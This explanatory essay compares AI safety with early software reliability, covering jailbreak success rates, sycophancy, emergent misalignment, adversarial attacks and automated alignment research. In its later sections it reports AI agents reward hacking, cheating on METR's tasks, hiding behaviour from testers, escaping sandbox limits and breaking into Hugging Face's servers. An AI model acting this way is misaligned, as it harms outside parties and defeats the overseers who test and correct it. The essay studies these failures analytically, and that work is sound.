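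The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has measured how much work it takes to defeat their safeguards. Its figures cover jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, not prompt injection. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second's. They still found a way through every system they tested.

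More training against known attacks may not keep producing such gains. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may contain the same one many times, so training on thousands of examples can still prepare the model for very few kinds of attack.

### A 1% success rate and unlimited tries

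A defence that stops 99% of attacks sounds strong, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after about 300. At 0.21%, the rate that OpenAI's own test implies for Astra, those figures rise to about 330 and 1,400. Making a model five times harder to hijack therefore means an attacker needs about five times as many attempts, which can still be very little work when each attempt is only a piece of text.

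In practice, attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one, ten and a hundred attempts with very strong attacks, which we can compare with the formula:

| Attempts | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

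The model withstood a hundred attempts far more often than the formula predicts. Some combinations of task and attack probably fail almost every time, while others succeed quickly, much as agents always complete some ordinary tasks and always fail others. This helps anyone whose agent does a job in the resistant group, but it helps the public less, because attackers can look for jobs where agents are vulnerable.

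An attacker with many targets may need only one attempt at each. If a million people let agents read their email, and an attacker sends each of them a message that hijacks 1% of the agents, the attacker controls 10,000 agents. The true number could be much higher or lower, because everyone who uses the same product has the same model, so a message that works on one person's agent is likely to work on many others. Providers can make repeated attempts harder by blocking suspicious accounts and watching for failures, as David C advises, but an attacker who practises elsewhere may produce few failures for the victim to notice.

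How much a 1% rate matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. It may be tolerable for an agent that only drafts replies for its user to read, but not for one that can move money on its own. A bank could greatly lower the risk by combining a resistant model with a rule enforced by ordinary software outside the model. If the software lets the agent pay only people the user has already approved, an attacker who hijacks the agent can't send money to a new account, however many times they try.

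## Whether a fault in an AI model can be found and fixed for good

Rules outside a model can limit the damage a fault does, but they don't remove it. The comparison's third premise, that what improved software will also improve AI, depends on removing faults. Programmers did this by finding the mistake behind a failure, fixing it and keeping a regression test, which fails if the mistake comes back. AI developers have a version of each step, but while they can often make a known fault much rarer, they can seldom show that it is gone.

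### Boyd Kane's five contrasts

Boyd Kane's 2025 essay *Why Your Boss Isn't Worried About AI* lists five beliefs that he considers reasonable about ordinary software but wrong about AI: faults lie in the code, careful reading finds them, a fixed bug stays fixed, the same input gives the same output, and programmers can build what a specification describes. Kane writes for people without technical training and admits that his claims about software are sweeping. He is mostly right about AI, but the five beliefs are less true of ordinary software than he suggests.

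Kane traces most faults in AI models to their training data. He thinks bad behaviour comes from the combined effect of large parts of that data, and one popular collection of training text has about 11 trillion words, which would take a person more than 85,000 years to read. In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) imagines a simpler case. If a script that prepares training data replaced a common C++ command with its Python equivalent, the model would learn to write faulty C++ every time. Someone could find and correct the script, but would then have to retrain the model. Software's worst faults often lie outside the code too, and Leveson and Turner observed that most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements.

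A model's mistake can sometimes be traced to its source, contrary to Kane's claim that nobody can do this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case. ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and the habit became much stronger with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared outputs from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs that didn't. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting.

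OpenAI's researchers found the cause by comparing outputs and scores, since they couldn't find it by reading the model's weights. The fault was also unusually easy to look for, because they could search for the word "goblin". But reading conventional code is also an unreliable way to find faults. PHP's source code was public, yet its worst flaws remained in it for about 14 years.

Goblins reappeared in OpenAI's models after the company had tried to remove them. It retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered mentions of creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them. Faults also recur in software, where a repair can fail, as PHP's 2012 patch did.

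Kane's point about repairs is still a good one, because programmers can learn more from a test than AI developers can. A programmer who fixes a bug can usually read the code and see why the fix covers every similar input, but an AI developer who retrains a model has no comparable reason to trust its response to the next prompt, even after trying a thousand others.

Kane's contrast between consistent programs and inconsistent models is weaker. He concedes that a model will respond identically to an identical prompt if its developer adds no randomness. He worries that a trivial change, such as a missing capital letter, can alter the answer, and the Princeton researchers also found that many models handle reworded prompts poorly. But conventional programs that do several things at once can be just as erratic, as the Therac-25 showed.

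Kane thinks developers can make a model meet narrow specifications, such as speaking English, but can't guarantee that it will meet general ones, such as never telling a user to commit a crime. OpenAI's experience supports him. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery when it released an update that it had to withdraw for being too flattering.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

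On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in enough detail that Willison (2025) compared it to a good post-mortem of a software outage.

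OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not single out one change as the cause.

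OpenAI's release checks missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went by the test results and the users' response and released it.

By Sunday 27 April the failure was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked without anyone having to understand the fault, but it removed only what the update had added, and the restored model was still somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI then responded as a software team would, adding tests for sycophancy to its release checks and promising to block launches over such behaviour even when other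 measurements looked good.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy by scoring its responses for it and using the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The blog essay *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes this but raises the concern that training against one visible behaviour will eventually produce subtler flattery. OpenAI's scores can't rule that out, because the company trained the model to do well on the same kind of score.

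OpenAI soon had to adjust the balance again because users found GPT-5 too formal. It made the model warmer and added remarks such as "Good question". In the announcement, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

Findings on whether the tendency has returned since then depend on how researchers test for it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran older kinds of test on recent models and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 measurements, which it takes as a sign that the tests have become too easy. But in *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in longer conversations and found that they tended to yield under sustained pressure. A simulated user pressed each model over five messages, for example to justify manipulating test data because a performance review was coming up.

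The test is harsher than ordinary use because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario, preferred the one that another model had failed, and counted even a single bad clause as a failure. But the results show that persistence still works on today's models. Instructing models to put accuracy first reduced one fault but tended to worsen another, by making them cold and dismissive. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found no steady improvement over three generations of Google's Gemini models. Sycophancy became less common, but it harmed accuracy more when it occurred. The extreme flattery of April 2025 has not obviously returned, but the tendency behind it has persisted.

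### Narrow training with broad effects

OpenAI's thumbs-up reward had unintended effects, and a series of experiments shows how far such effects can spread. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

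In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples from one field at a time, then asked it 44 questions chosen to bring out misaligned behaviour. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on bad advice in any of the fields caused misaligned behaviour outside that field, which training on good advice did not. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for giving wrong answers without showing it any.

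A mixture of good and bad examples could cause mild misalignment, which appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. These thresholds depend on how researchers define a misaligned answer. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows earlier work in using GPT-4o as a judge and counting answers as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Wang and colleagues used a stricter judge, so percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable.

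To explain the effect, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into patterns, called features, that people can often match to a concept. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training. Training it to give bad advice then makes it more likely to act like a character who would give such advice, and that character behaves badly in other ways too.

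Later work suggests that part of the pattern is there before the bad training begins. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict how aligned a retrained model's answers would be from the original model's internal activity on the same questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises findings of the effect in three other model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and notes that an affected model can still refuse openly harmful requests. A developer who tested only for refusals could therefore miss the change.

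Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and gave it only about 120 examples of secure code to train on. Its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the unrelated training had suppressed the broad misalignment without fully undoing its cause.

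### What researchers can locate inside a model

The toxic-persona feature can also give early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the researchers' ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, though that model scored 0% for misalignment on the main test.

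Researchers have also started to repair models internally. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes identifying the neurons most closely linked to sycophancy in two small Google models and retraining only those. The models then chose sycophantic answers less often on several tests. This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to finding the missing semicolon that Kane's imagined reader asks about. However, one of the tests had only 53 questions, and the models are much smaller than those in commercial use.

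In both studies the researchers knew what they were looking for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a relatively easy case because the misbehaviour was known, common and produced by a short period of training. They could identify the important features as candidates without their misalignment questions, but they needed those questions to show that the features affected behaviour. Finding a feature also doesn't show which training examples produced it. Developers can therefore use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to investigate a suspected fault, but they can't yet use it to certify that a model has no others.

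### Ten years of adversarial attacks

A repair is tested hardest when someone is trying to defeat it. Researchers have studied this for more than a decade, mostly with image classifiers. An attacker changes the pixels of a picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, and the model mistakes a cat for something else. Researchers have defined the problem precisely, for example as building a classifier that stays correct as long as no pixel changes by more than 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues report in *Position* (2025) that even this problem remains largely unsolved. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already complained in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that people proposing defences usually tested them badly, as others quickly showed.

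Rando and colleagues argue that faults are harder to find and fix in language models. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and an attacker can type anything. Researchers can improve an attack on an image in small steps, but text changes a whole word or token at a time, which makes the worst attack much harder to find automatically. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers often can't repeat one another's tests. The revised version of the paper concludes that the field "is not making any progress" on language models.

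In machine unlearning, researchers try to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as knowledge of biological weapons. But a model that no longer produces the information may still hold it in its weights, and an attacker who can retrain the model may be able to recover it. By contrast, a programmer who deletes a function from a program can check that it is gone.

Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They reply that developers have improved average resistance while barely improving the worst case. Later measurements partly support both sides. Attackers now have to do more work, which is progress, and OpenAI's automated attacker weakens the claim that the best attacks come from people. But the UK institute still broke every system it tested, so a general guarantee looks about as distant as before. The paper's title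 is too strong, but the distinction between average and worst-case resistance still holds.

Researchers have moved from toy problems to real security, so it is fair to object that slower progress is natural, but that doesn't bring a solution closer. SQL injection had a permanent fix partly because engineers could state exactly what the database must never do, and nobody has managed that for harmful speech.

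### Why learned systems may be easier to correct

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that intuitions from computer security make AI look harder to control than it is. Changing one character in a conventional program can stop it from running, but a neural network spreads what it has learned over billions of weights and usually works nearly as well if someone removes a few at random. A small error in training may therefore make the model only slightly worse, without opening a hole that ruins the whole system.

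They also think developers have unusually good control over a model, because developers can inspect and change every weight and replay the same situation as often as they like. When a model responds badly, training adjusts all its weights at once towards a better response. Human writing is full of judgements about right and wrong, so a model learns a great deal about human values before anyone trains it to behave well. On this view, a correction can be better than a patch because it extends to situations nobody thought to list.

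The repair of emergent misalignment is strong evidence that training against a fault can work well beyond the examples used. About 120 examples of sound health advice removed nearly all the misalignment that a model had learned from insecure code. In ordinary software, correcting one program does not fix an unrelated one. GPT-5's lower sycophancy with real users also suggests that training against a fault can generalize in this way.

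But in the same experiments, bad behaviour spread just as readily. Generalisation extends the effects of whatever reward a developer gives, including mistaken ones such as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal, and developers can't yet control how far those effects spread. Tolerance of random damage is also poor evidence of security. Random noise in a picture seldom fools an image classifier, but an attacker can choose a change of the same size that does. Pope and Belrose's argument is therefore strongest for reliability and for alignment in ordinary use, where most inputs resemble those a model has already handled well.

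### AI agents that repair other models

If a few good examples can correct a model, developers may mainly need to try many training methods quickly, and AI agents can do that. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty.

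For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model whose trained weights are public. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and ran it for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. The agents could see one another's results, but they were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

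For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 53%. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's ability to do mathematics, recall general knowledge or follow instructions.

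The agents made steady progress on all ten failures. Their top methods improved every model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea for every failure, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. But the researchers received no scores and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a separate test, giving agents a human idea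 to start from made no difference, which suggests they didn't need expert direction for this kind of work.

In another experiment, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. With Sonnet's best solution, which used only 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65% on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

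Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance. No cheating attempt became a reported method, but the researchers warn that these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

All of this depends on having a good test for the failure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers people can't easily check. Agents could make systematic mistakes that nobody notices, and developers could then feel confident about a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. They also note that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure, and that stronger human researchers with more time might have done better.

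They also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. Commercial models get a lot of such training, and the GPT-4o update showed that new rewards can weaken good behaviour that older ones had produced. A programmer's fix normally stays in the code until somebody changes that part of the program, but an AI developer has to check after each round of training whether earlier corrections still work.

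## Failures that come from what a system is trying to do

A programming mistake has no goal. The Therac-25's faulty counter went wrong whether or not a patient was on the table, and caused no more trouble once AECL repaired it. An AI agent can also fail by competently pursuing a goal in a way nobody wanted. So for alignment, the comparison's second premise depends on whether early software ever failed this way.

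### Bugs and pursued goals

Raghavan and Schneier (2026) write in *AIs as Modern Genies* that software usually fails by crashing, freezing or getting stuck, while agents increasingly fail by continuing down a path their users don't want. In one of their examples, an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The contrast is slightly overstated, because the Therac-25 also kept working while it gave patients overdoses.

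When something blocks its way, a faulty program stops or repeats the same action, whereas an agent pursuing a goal tries another route to the same result. Pursuing a goal in this sense is a pattern of behaviour and doesn't require feelings or awareness. Correcting a bug ends the failure, but closing one of an agent's routes leaves the goal in place, and the agent may find another route.

Agents acquire some of these habits through reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so an agent can learn reward hacking, which means earning the score in unintended ways. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied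 it into its answer and received a high score, and training then reinforced this behavior.

Reward hacking undermines testing because a pass no longer shows that the agent did the work. It also undermines repair because the agent may adapt to the test, which a bug in an ordinary program doesn't do. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and a monitor flags 90 of them. The developer trains the agent further, penalising the cheating in those 90 runs, and the monitor then flags none. The agent may have stopped cheating, or it may now cheat only in ways the monitor misses, and the developer can't tell which from the monitor's results.

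Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only during tests, its developer finds no fault to fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the safety group Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognized tests less often, or it may only have mentioned them less often.

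### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 an attempt to measure what Sol could do failed because the model cheated. METR (2026) ran Sol on its usual software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

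| How METR scores the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how much work the model will do without cheating. But it understates the model's ability if Sol could have completed some of those tasks properly. Leaving out the cheating runs doesn't solve the problem either, because METR then has no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

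METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR nevertheless found the open cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed and reported it, along with an incident in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such faults, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

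Engineers normally welcome a falling number of failures as a sign of maturity, but here it can be bad news. This complicates METR's argument, because many visible faults and few visible faults can both be bad signs. METR answers that outsiders can't tell the two cases apart by testing a finished model and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

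Two weeks after METR published this result, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular vulnerability in a program to retrieve a secret text, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. The test included 198 tasks that no model had solved, and its creators thought many of these were impossible.

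*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to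 work with other agents, and the rest used Sol.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

The unsolved tasks were a major cause. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

The agents broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about the scorer, rather than for answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without using the vulnerabilities. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they tried to make their flags look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received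 full marks, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Agents had also found a way around OpenAI's restrictions before. In earlier runs, they had been leaving one another messages since May. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and rebuilding the affected system erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board and a new way to reach the internet. They had some preparation, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier messages were circulating, but this still differs from a software bug, which doesn't come back by a different route after someone has fixed it.

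### What the transcripts show about intent

The transcripts show that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked a sample and found no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed.

Ethical reasoning sometimes restrained the agents. One asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that refused to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack joined in. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

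The agents often wrote about deceiving the automated scorer and getting past automatic security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The investigators also used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as expressing interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping other agents. Most had more than one reason. Some agents gave up their chance of completing their own task to run a risky experiment for the others, so not all of them were pursuing only their own scores. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents had worked in teams.

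This evidence has serious limits. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, though the investigators found only small trials of this. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

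OpenAI has looked at the first question itself and found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of it. One agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site gave it no way to do so. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This supports the view that training taught the model to look for unintended ways to complete tasks, but OpenAI has not shown that this training caused the attack. Nobody outside the company has checked its analysis.

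In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Newport doubts that transcripts reveal intentions at all. He cites research showing that models sometimes write plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached an answer. Models are also trained on a lot of science fiction about rebellious machines, and may imitate it. He thinks the agents' remarks are probably stock phrases that rationalise what the model was going to produce anyway.

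This is a good reason to ignore the agents' expressions of excitement and loyalty, but their actions are also evidence that they were pursuing a goal. Many kept working for days after they had the right flag, which is hard to explain unless the model was acting on the assumption that the scorer was strict. One of Newport's readers similarly replied that describing agents as having goals and beliefs leads to testable predictions. Here, the prediction would be that agents told how the scorer really works would submit their flags and stop.

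Newport also initially described the swarm as a few programs dividing up their own work. He corrected this on 1 September, after METR's account showed that hundreds of agents had started out independently.

### Alignment failure or neglected precautions

Many safety researchers see the incident mainly as a failure of alignment. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes it as the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they committed what would be a serious felony for a person. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". These researchers worry that more capable agents will find more routes to their goals and become better at concealing them. Sol's record gives this some support, since Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 and overstepped its instructions more often.

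Security practitioners tend to blame inadequate precautions at OpenAI. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in the company's monitoring and governance, and OpenAI's own account supports this. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI also had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

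Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position between the two in a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They call such incidents "primarily a security story" and think known methods would have prevented this one. But they don't think it is enough to apply 30-year-old security methods to agents, because those methods will fall behind as agents improve unless companies invest in better ones. They also admit they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

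Newport blames the decision to run such systems at all. He argues that a company that lets a model choose thousands of actions in a row, with powerful tools and no supervision, should expect it to drift from the original purpose. His readers objected that the agents had pursued a few technical aims persistently and well, which doesn't look like drift.

These explanations lead to different expectations about later incidents:

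| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Alignment failure | Incidents become more frequent and more harmful as models improve, even at careful companies, and agents hide them better |
| Neglected precautions | Incidents largely stop at companies that take ordinary precautions, however capable their models become |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Known methods are enough for now, but incidents will increase if investment in better ones falls behind agents' abilities |
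| Newport | Incidents continue wherever agents run for long periods with powerful tools and no supervision, but narrower systems avoid them |

The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins in July and blamed human error involving an outside partner. The similar behaviour of agents from two developers suggests a common tendency in the models, but the human error fits the security explanation. In the same article, the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens says there are both technical problems of alignment and problems of governance. He adds that some security researchers distrust the disclosures because they suspect companies use them to advertise how powerful their models are.

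To settle the dispute, researchers would need to count attempted attacks as well as successful ones, because good isolation can stop an attack without changing what the agents try to do. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that attempts can become much rarer. When the company gave models the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, their tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym fell by as much as a factor of 100. That is encouraging, but a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent started the message board.

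The security explanation is convincing about why the attack reached Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents attempted it. The comparison with early software fits only the security part. Microsoft also put features ahead of precautions until worms threatened its business, but none of its programs searched for a way into another company's systems because it couldn't complete a task.

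### Parallels in earlier software

Worms may be the nearest equivalent, since they spread without anyone directing them, and the Morris worm did more damage than its author intended. But a worm only repeats the methods its author gave it. Code Red, for example, could not infect a server whose owner had installed the patch.

Programs that search for a high score are a much closer match. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures by keeping those that moved fastest. He had to prevent tall creatures from winning by falling over, and he warned that evolution would inevitably exploit any bug in the simulated physics. About ten years ago, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and the agent kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the course.

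Reward hacking therefore dates back to at least the mid-1990s. But Sims's creatures could act only inside their simulation, and chess programs of the time could only move pieces. Most software people used in the 1990s didn't search for high scores, so we can learn almost nothing from its record about how often such failures will happen when a program that does search for them has internet access.

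Evaluation awareness has a parallel in products built to pass a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and fully controlled emissions only during it. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on the road and found up to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed this behaviour deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A model might learn to behave better under test without anyone intending it, and there may be no single rule for investigators to find.

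The researchers' method still applies, because developers can also measure how a model behaves in ordinary work. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI tested it on real coding tasks from its employees. In about 1 in 400 tasks, Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Transformer reports that GPT-5.5 did such things far less often.

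## How AI reaches its users, and how it is updated

The comparison's fourth premise is that AI will take about as long to improve as software did. Much of software's delay came after engineers had a fix, while old copies stayed in use. AI companies deliver most of their models differently, which removes some of that delay but creates problems that boxed software didn't have.

### Replacing every copy at once

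In the 1990s people bought software in a box and installed it themselves, and its maker had no way to change the copies it had sold. That is one reason Windows 95 and its successors stayed in homes for years after Microsoft had something safer. Automatic updates have helped, but they still take time. Microsoft's Autopatch service, probably one of the faster ones, typically takes seven days to offer a Windows patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). Many companies are much slower. Verizon found that the median time to patch a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025 (cited in Axios, *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026).

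Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer or a cloud company controls. When the developer replaces the model, every user gets the new one without doing anything. A developer can also withdraw a model almost instantly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the dispute seems to have been about whether users could jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered one greeting, and the next, 61 seconds later, produced an error. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted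 the order.

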